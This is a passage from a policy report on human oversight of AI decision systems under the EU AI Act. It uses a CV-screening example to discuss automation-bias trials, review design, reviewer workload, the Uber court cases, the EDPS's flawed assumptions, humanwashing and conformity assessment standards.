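The AI Act's only explicit remedy for automation bias is awareness, which is easy to sell as an online course or an on-screen notice. The theory is that people who know about the bias will guard against it.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan in mid-2025. All 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of AI-literacy training, which included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three of the cases.

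Doctors given sound advice scored 84.9% on average, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the gap was 14 points. Reading a wrong answer probably had a larger effect than this, because half of the second group's cases came with sound advice and not everyone looked at the advice. About 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

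The trial shows that 20 hours of training did not make doctors immune to over-reliance, and few employers will give recruiters nearly that much. It doesn't show that the training was useless, because every participant had received it and untrained doctors might have done even worse. A fair test would randomly assign the training, then give everyone the same mix of right and wrong advice.

A course that dwells on AI failures may also teach recruiters to distrust the screener in general, when they need to know which of its outputs to distrust. They seem more likely to learn this through practice on cases like their own, followed by the right answers, but a vendor can't prepare such cases without the employer's help.

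Laux and Ruschemeier think the Act unnecessarily limits the remedies by referring only to awareness. They point to proposals for reducing racial and gender bias in American courts, which include reminders in the work interface but also a slower pace, simpler tasks and records that can reveal a pattern across many decisions. Slowing a recruiter down might reduce over-reliance without making the recruiter more aware of it.

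### Judging the case before seeing the AI's answer

Some software hides the AI's output until reviewers have recorded their own judgement. This is meant to prevent anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. It also forces reviewers to look at the case.

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared AI-first and doctor-first analysis, using 70 American doctors and a customised version of GPT-4. One group saw the AI's analysis of a written case before giving their own. The other answered first, using conventional resources, and then saw the AI's analysis. In both groups, the software then showed where doctor and AI agreed and disagreed, and commented on each diagnosis.

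Doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85%. Those who answered first scored 75% before seeing the analysis and 82% afterward. The three-point difference in final scores was not statistically significant, and the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about ten points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts of the answer that would most affect a patient, the doctors who answered first did significantly worse, by 8.9 points.

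Judging first may still reduce over-reliance. The researchers planted no errors, and the AI alone averaged 87%, well above the unaided doctors. When the AI is usually better than the reviewer, staying close to its answer raises the average score, and any feature that encourages independence may lower it. Among doctors who answered first, seeing the AI's analysis improved those crucial parts of the answer in 36% of cases and made them worse in 8%. An employer concerned mainly about the cases that got worse might still prefer this order.

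The trial also found, unexpectedly, that in a sample of cases where the doctor answered first, the AI's supposedly independent analysis included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI went first. Everett and colleagues interpret this as the AI anchoring on the doctor. A recruiter who typed "probably not suitable" into a similar tool could mistake an echo of that judgment for a second opinion. Developers can prevent this by withholding the reviewer's answer until the AI has finished its analysis.

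In the hiring example, the bigger obstacle is time. To judge every application before seeing the screener's output, the recruiter must read all 8,000 CVs, which takes about 670 hours a year at five minutes each. Doing this for a random sample is more realistic. It would keep the recruiter in practice and show how often the screener disagrees with an independent reader, but it would not protect applicants outside the sample.

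### Delays and prompts to think

Researchers use the term "cognitive forcing functions" for features that interrupt quick acceptance of an AI's answer. Examples include a requirement that reviewers make their own judgment before seeing that answer, a timer that blocks the "accept" button, a checklist, and questions reviewers must answer before continuing.

*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested two kinds of question on 214 people. Participants reviewed an AI's plan and draft for each of five workplace writing tasks, such as analysing a set of product reviews. Three of the five tasks contained planted errors. One group had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, another had to consider how the result would change if a key step were different, a third did both, and a control group was asked neither question.

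The assumptions group accepted the fewest flawed drafts and the what-if group the most. That was the only significant difference, and neither group differed significantly from people who had no prompt, though the researchers conclude that the assumptions prompt reduced over-reliance most effectively. The accuracy results are even less clear. The assumptions group was the most accurate in the raw figures, but after adjustment for the tasks and for participants' characteristics, its odds of giving accurate feedback were less than half those of the control group.

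Even so, participants rated the what-if prompt as more helpful. A vendor choosing between these two prompts based on customer feedback would have picked the one with which people accepted more errors.

Earlier evidence was more favourable. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) reported an experiment with 199 people in which three forcing designs significantly reduced over-reliance compared with two simple kinds of explanation. Much of the interest in such designs goes back to this result. However, *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* points out that the designs also made people less likely to follow the AI when it was right, which can cancel out the gain in accuracy.

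Participants also disliked the prompts, according to *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* in Communications of the ACM. The article quotes a more hopeful view, that professionals in fields such as healthcare or law may tolerate more friction because the stakes are higher. That would help with doctors and judges, but perhaps less with a recruiter who must get through 200 applications by evening.

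The benefit in the 2021 experiment was larger for people who enjoy effortful thinking, a trait psychologists call need for cognition. *AI Watchdog* reports that in a later experiment on psychiatric decisions about the risk of violence, with 373 participants, three forcing designs failed to reduce the AI's influence, particularly among people low in this trait. The prompts may therefore be least effective for reviewers who don't enjoy effortful thinking, even though they need the prompts most.

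A timer is the easiest of these features to build and to get around. A 30-second delay on each of 8,000 rejections takes up 67 hours of the recruiter's year, and the recruiter can spend all of that time looking at another window. A question about the CV, such as the applicant's highest qualification, at least requires the recruiter to open it, whereas a box marked "I have reviewed this recommendation" can be ticked without opening the CV.

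### A second reviewer

A second reviewer is a staffing decision, but software can assign the cases, hide each person's answer from the other and compare the results. What this achieves depends on the rule for combining the two answers. Suppose two recruiters each have a 60% hit rate and a 5% false alarm rate, and their mistakes are unrelated:

| Arrangement | Wrong rejections caught | Correct rejections reversed |
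|---|---|---|
| One recruiter | 240 of 400 | 380 of 7,600 |
| Two recruiters, either can reverse | 336 of 400 | 741 of 7,600 |
| Two recruiters, both must agree to reverse | 144 of 400 | 19 of 7,600 |

An employer that required both recruiters to agree before reversing a rejection would catch fewer errors than it would with one recruiter. It would be better to have a third person carefully read the CVs the two recruiters disagree about. There would be 914 of these, of which 192 (21%) would have been wrongly rejected, compared with 5% of all rejected CVs.

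The benefit of adding a second recruiter depends mostly on the assumption that the two recruiters' mistakes are unrelated, as it did for the two-person rule on biometric matches. Two recruiters who see the same score and the same persuasive explanation will tend to miss the same errors. If their mistakes coincided completely, the employer would pay two recruiters for the results of one. Each may also read less carefully, expecting the other to notice any problem.

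Breast-screening programmes in many European countries have long had two radiologists read each mammogram, so double review is feasible where the stakes justify it. But radiologists who read a scan without AI aren't both swayed by the same score. To keep that advantage, the employer would have to hide the AI screener's score from at least one of the recruiters.

### Whether a laboratory result transfers

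A vendor that cites an experiment in its marketing assumes that the effect will carry over to the customer's staff and cases. It may not, since similar forcing designs worked in one setting and failed in another.

Reviewers can differ greatly even within one profession. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a small simulation with 20 radiology residents assessing breast-imaging cases, found that susceptibility to the AI's estimates depended strongly on level of training. A feature tested on senior specialists could therefore affect junior staff quite differently. The researchers see such simulations as a way for institutions to test how their clinicians work with an AI before using it on real patients.

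Most of these experiments also observe people in a single session, when a prompt is still new. Participants in the study by Ghosh and colleagues answered questions on five tasks in about an hour, while a recruiter would see the same question thousands of times and would soon learn the quickest way to get past it. In most experiments the AI also makes errors more often than it would in real use, which gives participants more reason to stay alert.

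Laboratory results can also be too pessimistic. In a trial with real patients, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* looked for signs that specialists simply adopted the assessments of a chatbot used before the consultation. A statistical classifier could hardly distinguish the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from the notes of those who didn't. This suggests that the doctors did not copy its assessments wholesale. But they may have paid the chatbot little attention, and the comparison does not show how they would have responded if it had made a serious error.

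A customer should ask the vendor for a comparison of the product with and without the feature, on the same kind of task, that reports both hit rates and false alarm rates. If the vendor has none, the customer can run a small trial by switching the feature on for a random half of its cases and using known errors to check the results.

### Which features have support

| Feature | Where the evidence supports it | What remains unsupported |
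|---|---|---|
| Explanations | Tasks where they make an error quick to verify; step-by-step reasoning also improved radiologists' accuracy | A general reduction in over-reliance |
| Confidence scores | Selecting cases for human review, if calibrated | The claim that displaying them helps reviewers catch more errors |
| Warnings and awareness training | Informing people that the bias exists | Protection against wrong advice |
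| Judging first | Diagnosis, where it beat having no AI | An advantage over seeing the AI first |
| Delays and prompts | Some short decision tasks, compared with simple explanations | Better accuracy; review of long drafts; psychiatric risk decisions |
| Second reviewer | Cases where the two people judge independently | Its benefit when both see the same AI output |

For CV screening, the most promising feature to buy is an explanation that cites a specific fact and links to where the recruiter can check it in the CV. This should help recruiters catch misread qualifications and missing dates. It won't reveal that the screener marks down applicants with career breaks, because each of those rejections can come with an accurate explanation.

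## Reviewers' time, competence and authority in practice

A link from an explanation to the CV helps only if the recruiter has time to follow it, knows what to look for and is free to act on what they find. These conditions depend on the employer, but in several deployments the organisation set up a review step without providing them.

### How long review takes

Reading 8,000 rejected CVs a year at five minutes each takes about 667 hours, roughly 40% of a full-time job. If the employer allows 200 hours, the recruiter has 90 seconds per rejection. The five-minute figure is an assumption, but an employer can replace it with a real one by timing a few dozen careful reviews before deciding how many people to assign.

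The time a reviewer needs depends on the judgement involved. The EDPS notes that it takes less time to confirm that a picture shows someone driving than to decide whether it shows a traffic offence. Similarly, a recruiter can check in seconds whether a CV lists a required licence, but may need much longer than five minutes to judge whether unusual experience makes up for a missing degree.

Annual totals also hide peaks in workload. One popular vacancy might produce 200 rejections in a day, which would take nearly 17 hours to read carefully. The recruiter then has to rush the reviews or keep applicants waiting.

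Disagreeing with the screener takes time too. The recruiter with a 60% hit rate and a 5% false alarm rate makes 620 reversals a year. If each takes another ten minutes to record a reason and get the hiring manager to look again, reversals use up 103 of the 200 hours and leave less than 45 seconds to read each CV. A recruiter who is falling behind can save time by agreeing with the screener more often, even if no manager discourages reversals.

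With a fixed budget, the employer has to choose between many quick reviews and fewer careful ones. In 200 hours, the recruiter can carefully review 2,400 rejections. A random 2,400 would include about 120 of the 400 errors, and the recruiter would catch 72 of them. Spending 90 seconds on every rejection would catch as many if the recruiter spotted only 18% of the errors at that speed. Quick review of everything may catch more errors than careful review of a sample, but the employer can't know without testing its own recruiter at both speeds.

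### Uber's risk team

In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal examined a human review process that seemed rigorous as Uber described it. Four drivers had lost their accounts after Uber accused them of fraud. According to *Uber judgment*, a commentary by the law firm BDK Advokati, Uber told the court that software first applied dozens of rules to detect possible fraud, and that two members of its operational risk team made the final decision. Internal protocols required these employees to consider facts beyond the software's findings. *March 2021*, WageIndicator's summary of the first court case, records that both also had to agree before deactivating an account.

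The first court accepted that people had made the decisions. The Court of Appeal disagreed for three of the four drivers, finding that the reviews were not "much more than a purely symbolic act" (quoted in Fountain Court Chambers, 2023, a note by a barrister who advised the drivers' lawyer). The three deactivations therefore counted as solely automated decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR.

The court objected mainly to Uber's evidence. Uber had described a procedure but had not explained how its employees influenced the outcome, and the court saw no sign that anyone had contacted the three drivers or let them give their side. WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a summary of the appeal, adds that the court had no examples or figures for cases in which the risk team had contacted a driver after a temporary block and based its decision on the conversation. The judgment shows that a company can lose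 because it can't demonstrate what its reviewers contributed. It doesn't establish that the two employees failed to look at the files.

In the fourth driver's case, by contrast, the court found real human intervention sufficiently plausible because Uber said it had interviewed the driver before the deactivation, and nobody disputed this. An interview can bring in information that the software lacked, and it leaves evidence that a court can check, though it doesn't guarantee a good decision, since the reviewer may have already made up their mind. A recruiter can get both benefits by phoning an applicant about an unclear qualification.

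The ruling may also give companies an incentive to prove human involvement so that they can avoid explaining their algorithms. In *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, a commentary in a Dutch law journal, Metikoš (2023) criticises the court for limiting the GDPR's right to information about the logic of an automated decision to fully automated ones. On the court's reading, a company that proves real human involvement no longer owes this information, even if an algorithm played a crucial part. Metikoš prefers the broader reading that Austria's data protection authority adopted in 2020.

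In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber almost €825 million for deactivating drivers' accounts between 2018 and 2022. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. The authority found that Uber had automatically suspended accounts on suspicion of fraud or because of low customer ratings, and automatically closed accounts whose ratings stayed low. It also found that Uber has since stopped the violations. Uber has appealed. Sterling reported for Reuters, in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, that a spokesperson called the fine disproportionate and said the company's policies include human reviews.

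The temporary suspensions matter for anyone designing an approval gate, because a driver whose account is blocked loses income while waiting for a person to make the final decision. A CV screener can cause a similar problem by putting applicants on hold until the recruiter reaches them. If the vacancy closes first, they are in effect rejected without human review, even though the gate stopped the rejection email.

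### Freedom to disagree

According to the EDPS, the Polish managers who discouraged or banned changes to the job seekers' categories feared scrutiny from higher authorities. The EDPS also lists excessive workloads, insufficient training, a lack of clear guidance on when and how to override, and results presented in a way that made it hard to judge whether they fitted the person. Better software could have improved the presentation, but the other obstacles were matters of staffing and management that a more prominent override button would not have removed.

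Reviewers may also hold back from overruling a system without being told to, because, as the EDPS points out, they may fear the consequences if the system later proves right. If the recruiter reverses a rejection and the applicant performs badly in the job, a manager can trace the decision to them, whereas the company will probably never learn of a wrong rejection that they let stand. An employer can reduce this imbalance by checking a sample of the rejections the recruiter accepts as strictly as it checks reversals.

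A person can therefore have formal authority over a decision that is automated in practice. Police in Durham, England, began using a tool in 2017 that rated suspects' risk of reoffending. Officers still decided between custody and rehabilitation, but the EDPS reports that they often followed the tool. It says that where people rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the deployer should arrange oversight as if the system were deciding by itself.

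An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. They might do so because they defer to the system or because it is usually right, so the figure is best used as a reason to examine how the officers work.

Authority over single cases also does little to fix a fault in the system. In 2020, the exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise school grades in England, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm. If the recruiter discovers that the screener marks down applicants for career breaks, reversing those rejections one at a time is a poor remedy. Someone at the employer needs the power to suspend the screener and demand a correction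 from the provider, and the recruiter has to know who that is.

### Twelve assumptions the EDPS calls flawed

The EDPS paper, published in September 2025, is organised around assumptions that organisations make when they add a person to an automated process, and it illustrates each with a case. The last column below is a judgement of whether the provider or the deployer can do more about the problem, and some entries are debatable.

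| Flawed assumption | The EDPS's illustration | Who can act |
|---|---|---|
| The system will operate only in the conditions its designers expected | Tesla's Autopilot missing a white truck against a bright sky, 2016 | Both |
| The system will hand unusual cases to a person | Babylon Health's symptom checker missing serious conditions | Provider |
| Automation doesn't influence human judgement | Radiologists following wrong suggestions on mammograms | Both |
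| A decision isn't automated if a person supervises it | Durham's reoffending tool | Deployer |
| Reviewers have the authority to decide | Ofqual's grading algorithm | Deployer |
| People and machines work better together | Pilots struggling with automated controls on the Boeing 737 MAX | Both |
| Reviewers have suitable means to override | Poland's profiling of the unemployed | Both |
| Transparency and explanations improve oversight | Clinicians choosing worse antidepressants after wrong but simply explained advice | Provider |
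| Oversight can make up for a system's defects | IBM's Watson for Oncology recommending unsafe treatments | Both |
| Reviewers know what to do | Basque judges and police unsure how to use a score for partner violence | Deployer |
| Reviewers are able to do it | The Uber test car in Arizona | Both |
| Reviewers have fitting intentions | Robodebt | Deployer |

On this classification, the deployer is at least partly responsible for ten of the twelve problems. A company that bought software to solve the provider's problems would still have to deal with most of the list.

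The cases show that each assumption can fail, but not how often, because the EDPS chose them to illustrate failure. Their quality also varies. The antidepressant case is a controlled experiment with 220 clinicians, while the account of Watson rests on an article on the blogging platform Medium. The Ofqual case concerns a powerless advisory group rather than a reviewer who lacked authority over individual grades.

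### What the EDPS recommends instead

The EDPS builds on the four conditions set out by Sterz and colleagues but replaces self-control with agency, meaning the ability to override the system when appropriate. The other three are a means to intervene, access to the relevant information and fitting intentions. The EDPS also stresses that organisations share the responsibility for meeting the conditions, so an employer can't simply tell the recruiter to be more vigilant.

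The EDPS's first recommendation is stable jobs with fair pay and healthy hours. It gives the example of content moderators, who often work for subcontractors and have seconds to judge violent material that an automated system has flagged. An employer that paid a contractor a fixed price per CV to review its rejections would put the reviewers under similar, though milder, pressure.

Training should cover how the system works, what the reviewer may do and which tools they have. The EDPS also wants reviewers to see cases in which the system was wrong, citing research in which direct exposure to failures reduced automation bias. General instruction in AI is less specific, and the doctors who received it in the Pakistani trial were still susceptible to wrong advice. Reviewers should also know which kind of mistake matters more. An employer might tell its recruiter, for example, to accept several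 unnecessary interviews to save one good applicant. Without that instruction, the recruiter would have to guess how to balance hits against false alarms.

The EDPS asks for criteria where no objectively right answer exists. Recruiters, for example, need criteria for whether voluntary work counts as experience. Without them, two recruiters could reverse different rejections, and neither the employer nor an applicant could tell which recruiter was mistaken.

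Training cannot always replace expertise in the subject. The EDPS says that challenging a system that reads scans or scores borrowers may require knowledge of radiology or finance. McClune (2026), in *AI's human in the loop means you*, argues that many companies dismissed experienced staff to pay for AI and now hire them back as contractors, often at higher rates, to supervise the software. Her opinion column gives no figures for how many companies do this. Still, an employer that buys screening software and counts a recruiter's salary as a saving may have to spend that money on oversight.

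The paper also presents Laux's proposal for "institutionalised distrust", meaning arrangements designed on the assumption that reviewers may be mistaken or biased. Organisations would have to justify using a system, involve several people in oversight, rotate oversight roles, and publish test results on how well oversight works. People affected could challenge the arrangements in court. Rotation might stop a reviewer from growing too close to the provider or the employer, but it also removes people who have learned where the system fails. Rotation seems better suited to auditors than to the recruiter. Laux says these measures would not make AI systems free of risk.

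### Approval requests from AI agents

AI agents can multiply the number of reviews. Suppose an agent handles the employer's rejections and asks the recruiter for permission before it opens each CV, before it changes the application's status and before it sends the email. That makes 24,000 requests a year, so a budget of 200 hours allows 30 seconds for each. The first two actions are harmless or easy to undo, so the recruiter almost always approves them. After several hundred such requests, the recruiter may approve the email out of habit even when it is wrong, a problem known as approval fatigue. The EDPS describes the same decline in vigilance among people who monitor systems that rarely fail.

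Reviewers with a high volume of cases can also be tempted to delegate the job to AI. McClune cites a September 2026 report by 404 Media that several contractors who graded AI answers for OpenAI had lost their jobs for using AI to do the grading. They were helping to train a model rather than overseeing a high-risk system, and a few dismissals don't show how common the practice is. But an employer that counts only completed reviews couldn't detect it.

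A high acceptance rate does not prove fatigue, however. If 98% of an agent's proposed actions are sound, a perfect reviewer accepts 98% of them. And asking for approval less often can improve oversight if the remaining requests are better chosen. Suppose the agent opens CVs and changes statuses freely, and asks the recruiter only about 2,400 of the emails. These are the 1,000 rejections that the screener flags as uncertain and a random 1,400 of the other 7,000. The recruiter now answers a tenth as many requests, with five minutes for each:

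| Use of 200 hours | Requests | Time for each | Wrong rejections among them | Caught at a 60% hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every action | 24,000 | 30 seconds | 400 | Unlikely to reach 60% |
| Every email | 8,000 | 90 seconds | 400 | Unlikely to reach 60% |
| Random emails | 2,400 | 5 minutes | 120 | 72 |
| Flagged emails and a random sample | 2,400 | 5 minutes | 200 | 120 |

Experienced users may go further, letting an agent run and interrupting it when something looks wrong. In Baum and Laux's terms, they exchange a gate for a switch. Someone who has learned where the agent tends to fail might oversee it better this way than by approving every step, but a bored user will also approve fewer steps. An employer can't tell the two apart by counting approvals, and would have to look at whether people step in when the agent makes a serious mistake.

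With selective review, nobody checks the rejections of 5,600 applicants in the example, and about 200 of these rejections are wrong. The EDPS warns that errors outside a sample may go unnoticed and leave people without an immediate remedy, especially if the system performs worse for particular groups. Applicants with career breaks would be badly served if the screener rejected them with high confidence and so rarely flagged them. The EDPS therefore recommends samples that represent different groups, with closer checking where the risk is high or confidence is low. Applicants also need a clear way to appeal.

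The law may be a bigger obstacle than the statistics. If no person takes part in those 5,600 decisions, they are likely to count as solely automated under the GDPR, and the employer would need one of the regulation's exceptions. The employer's lawyers might think it safer to check every rejection for 90 seconds, even if that caught fewer errors, but the Uber ruling suggests that a court may not find a hurried check sufficient either.

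### When the reviewer takes the blame

When something goes wrong, a reviewer may become what Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone protects the driver, but here the reviewer takes the blame, which protects the system's reputation.

The EDPS compares this to the phrase "pilot error", which can hide poor training, confusing controls or pressure from an airline. It recommends that investigators look for causes in the whole arrangement. If a controller misses a critical alert, for example, investigators should ask why the system produced more alerts than anyone could handle and why the procedures didn't help the controller act in time.

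Oversight software can make it easier to blame the wrong person. A log shows that the recruiter's account accepted a wrong rejection at 14:02. It usually doesn't show that a manager had allotted 200 hours for work that needed 667, which left the recruiter too little time to read most of the CVs carefully. The employer could correct this with little effort by storing the caseload, the hours assigned and the approver's name with the log.

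This doesn't excuse every reviewer. In the Arizona crash, investigators faulted the safety driver as well as Uber. A recruiter who has five minutes per CV, proper training and a manager who welcomes reversals is also responsible for reading what they sign. Elish's concept applies where an organisation assigns responsibility without matching control. The AI Act's fines apply to providers and deployers, but the Act doesn't stop an employer from disciplining or dismissing the recruiter.

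### Humanwashing

Companies may also benefit from a reviewer's presence before anything goes wrong. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) use the title term for language that makes an AI system look safe by mentioning a human, much as greenwashing makes a product look environmentally friendly. Their main target is the phrase "human in the loop".

The phrase "in the loop" literally describes how an operator controls a remote machine. Sensors send information to the operator, the operator sends commands to the machine, and the sensors report the result. Wilson, Swana and colleagues argue that deployed decision systems have no such return path. A rejected applicant's data come from many sources, and the decision doesn't routinely flow back to those sources. Wilson, Swana and colleagues also distinguish being kept informed from being in control. A manager who receives a weekly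 report on the screener is "in the loop" in the everyday sense, but takes no part in any rejection.

They also see legal reasons for the vagueness. The GDPR's rules on solely automated decisions exclude systems in which a human plays a role, and the EU's proposed AI Liability Directive, since withdrawn, would have done the same. Both gave companies a reason to mention a person without explaining what the person does.

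The paper is a conceptual argument. It doesn't count misleading claims or show that customers believe them, so the extent of humanwashing remains unknown. Whenever someone mentions a human in the loop, the paper recommends asking what effect the person has on decisions and what evidence there is for that effect. These questions seem more important than its objection to the metaphor. Uber's statement that its policies include human reviews, for instance, answers neither of them.

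Wilson, Swana and colleagues cite Vaccaro and colleagues' analysis of more than a hundred studies as evidence that adding a person may not help. On average, people working with AI performed worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The losses were in decision tasks, while tasks that involved creating something showed gains. Combinations did worse when the AI was better than the people than when it was not. Wilson, Swana and colleagues infer that improving a model may worsen the combination's results.

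That is a serious warning for employers who expect recruiters to correct a screening tool that is more accurate than they are. But average performance counts all mistakes equally, even though a wrong rejection usually does more harm than an unnecessary interview.

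## How compliance with the oversight requirement is assessed

Before a high-risk AI system goes on sale, the AI Act requires an assessment of whether people can effectively oversee it. For a CV screener, the company selling it makes this assessment itself. The procedure, called a conformity assessment, ends with a CE mark, which manufacturers also put on toys and medical devices to declare that they meet EU rules. An employer could easily take the mark as proof that its recruiter can catch the screener's errors.

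### From the technical file to the CE mark

The software company goes through five steps:

1. It compiles a technical file. Under Annex IV of the Act, this describes the system and how the company developed and tested it, and includes an assessment of the human oversight measures the system needs.
2. It sets up a quality management system, which is a set of written procedures for designing, testing, monitoring and correcting its AI systems.
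3. It carries out its own check under Annex VI. It verifies that the quality management system meets the Act's requirements, that the file shows the screener does too, and that the design process and the plan for monitoring the screener after sale match the file.
4. It signs an EU declaration of conformity, which makes it responsible for the screener's compliance, and keeps the declaration and the file for ten years.
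5. It adds the CE mark, in digital form for software, and registers the screener in an EU database.

The European Parliament and Council's July 2026 amendment lets smaller companies submit a simplified technical file, on a form the Commission must provide, and scale their quality management to their size. They must still reach the level of protection the Act requires.

The third step matters most for oversight, and Annex VI prescribes no method for it. The company could read its own list of oversight features, find an override button and a paragraph on automation bias, and conclude that the screener complies. Or it could have recruiters review rejections that include known errors, and put the results in the file. Annex IV provides for such results by requiring the metrics the company used to measure compliance with the Act's requirements, along with signed test reports. But it doesn't specify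 which metrics to use for oversight.

The amended Act requires the file to "demonstrate" compliance, which favours the second approach, since a list of features demonstrates only that the features exist. But a company that took the first approach would probably face no objection before the sale, because no authority has to approve a CV screener's file in advance.

One reason to let companies check themselves is that they know their systems better than an outsider does. Authorities can also demand the file later and fine a company whose declaration turns out to be wrong. Mandatory outside assessment would need enough qualified assessors, and the European Parliament and Council acknowledged in the amendment that member states were late in setting up their assessment arrangements. The weakness of self-checking is that each company decides whether to pay for a test with recruiters that might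 delay the launch.

### The deployer's reviewers are missing

A provider must comply when it puts the system on the market or into service, as the draft standard reproduced on CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) page states. A customer may not have chosen a reviewer by then.

Suppose two employers buy the same screener. The first gives its recruiter five minutes per CV and welcomes decisions to overrule the screener, and the recruiter catches 240 of the 400 wrong rejections. The second allows 20 seconds per CV, and its recruiter catches 20 of the 400. Both screeners carry the same CE mark, supported by the same file. If the first employer later cuts its recruiter's hours by half, nobody has to repeat the assessment, because only a substantial modification of the system itself triggers a new one.

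Some of the Act's requirements do cover how oversight works in the deployer's workplace. Providers must monitor their systems after sale, and a careful provider could ask customers for data on overrides and missed errors. Some deployers must also assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before first using it, and the assessment must describe how they will carry out human oversight. This duty applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance, but not to most private employers that use AI to screen CVs.

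Even where the Act requires the description, it may not reveal much, because a welfare office could complete it honestly before its officials had reviewed a single case. Under the amendment, the EU's AI Office must develop a questionnaire template, possibly with an automated tool, to simplify the task. Deployers may also reuse parts of the impact assessment they have already written under data protection law.

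The gap is smaller if a company builds an AI system for its own use. A bank that is both provider and deployer could include its own loan officers in the tests before it signs the declaration, though Annex VI doesn't require it to.

### Harmonised standards and the presumption of conformity

An agreed description of good oversight would make the assessment easier for providers, and harmonised standards are meant to supply one. These are European standards that the European Commission requests from standards organisations. For AI, it has asked CEN and CENELEC for standards in ten areas, including human oversight. Their joint AI committee draws on experts from industry, academia and civil society. The Commission compares each finished standard with the Act and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal.

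Following a standard is voluntary, but a system that complies with a cited standard is presumed to conform to the requirements that standard covers. According to the Commission, this shifts the burden of proof to public authorities. Suppose an authority suspects that recruiters cannot effectively oversee the screener. The provider has to show that the screener satisfies Article 14, unless it has followed a cited standard that covers that article, in which case the authority has to show that the screener does not satisfy it. The authority could still do so with an experiment in which well-trained recruiters with plenty of time missed nearly all the errors, but it would have to organise and pay for the experiment.

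Under the European Commission's standardisation request, the presumption of conformity applies only to the requirements in Articles 9 to 15 of the Act that a standard covers. An annex to each standard lists which clauses correspond to which parts of the Act. The deployer's duty to assign competent, trained and supported reviewers is in Article 26, so even an excellent standard on human oversight would create no presumption that an employer's recruiter has enough time or authority.

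According to the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert, the standards organisations adopted EN 18286 on quality management, the only finished standard for the Act, in July 2026, and its citation in the Official Journal took effect on 14 October. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) calls the standard a "fundamental step towards regulatory compliance" and links it mainly to Article 17, the Act's rule on quality management.

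A vendor that advertises compliance with EN 18286 is therefore describing how it runs its business. The October 2025 draft uses the usual quality-management definition of effectiveness, the "extent to which planned activities are realized and planned results are achieved". If the software company plans to add an override button and write a chapter on automation bias, it completes its planned activities by doing both. Whether recruiters catch errors affects its effectiveness only if the company made that one of its planned results. The standard could still help oversight indirectly. The draft has sections on testing, staff competence and monitoring after sale, and a company with orderly procedures is more likely to act when a customer reports that recruiters keep missing the same error.

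### When an outside body takes part

For some systems, the assessment involves a notified body, an independent organisation that a state designates to carry out conformity assessments. Whether it must take part often depends on whether suitable standards exist:

| Type of system | Who carries out the assessment | Effect of having no cited standard on human oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Most listed uses, including hiring and credit scoring | The provider | None |
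| Biometric systems on the Act's list | The provider or a notified body, at the provider's choice, if the provider has fully applied the relevant standards | A notified body must take part |
| Regulated products, such as medical devices | Depends on the product's own legislation | Manufacturers can't use an option to avoid outside assessment that depends on applying standards |

The Commission can also adopt "common specifications" to fill in for missing standards, and following these can have the same effect.

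The last row follows from the July 2026 amendment. Some product laws let manufacturers assess their own products if they apply harmonised standards. For a product that contains a high-risk AI system, the European Parliament and Council allow this only if the standards or specifications cover all the Act's requirements for such systems, including human oversight. The delay to the oversight standard can therefore force a manufacturer to pay for outside assessment. The provider of a CV screener may assess its own system with or without a standard.

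Under Annex VII, the procedure for biometric systems, the notified body examines the quality management system and the technical file. It can demand further evidence or tests, and must carry out suitable tests itself if the provider's do not satisfy it. It could therefore ask a face recognition vendor to show that two reviewers work independently, not just that the software requires two clicks. Annex VII doesn't specifically require an experiment with reviewers, so much depends on how the body interprets effective oversight. When police, migration or asylum authorities will use the system, a public supervisory authority takes the notified body's place.

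Notified bodies for regulated products may also be new to assessing human oversight. Under the amendment, those that already work under product law can assess AI requirements straight away if earlier checks covered matters such as their independence and competence. They have until 28 January 2028 to apply for designation under the AI Act. This avoids a shortage of assessors, but a body that has long tested the electrical safety of medical devices may have little experience of testing whether a doctor notices a wrong recommendation.

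Even a thorough outside assessment takes place before sale. A notified body could find that ten radiologists in a test caught most of a system's errors, which would be far better evidence than a list of features. But it couldn't know how many scans a hospital would later give each radiologist per hour.

### The draft standard on human oversight

The standard most relevant to Article 14, prEN 18229-3, is still a draft. It is mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service, according to StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* entry. Germany's standards organisation published the English version on 7 August 2026 and accepted comments until 7 October.

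The contents page, in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), lists these topics among others:

- the time available for a person to react
- overload and conflict
- cases where real-time human intervention is technically infeasible
- review after the event, intervention on an alert, and continuous monitoring
- measures for the deployer to carry out, and limits on residual risk
- functions to disregard, override or reverse an output, and to bring the system to a safe state
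- the independence and competence of people who check biometric matches

One heading reads "Testing for automation bias". A requirement to measure how often reviewers accept wrong outputs would go well beyond a duty to warn them. But the heading doesn't show whether the clause requires such a test, recommends one, or lets the provider replace it with something else. The page numbers show only that the clause is short, because it shares a single page with the clause on awareness of automation bias and the start of the next topic.

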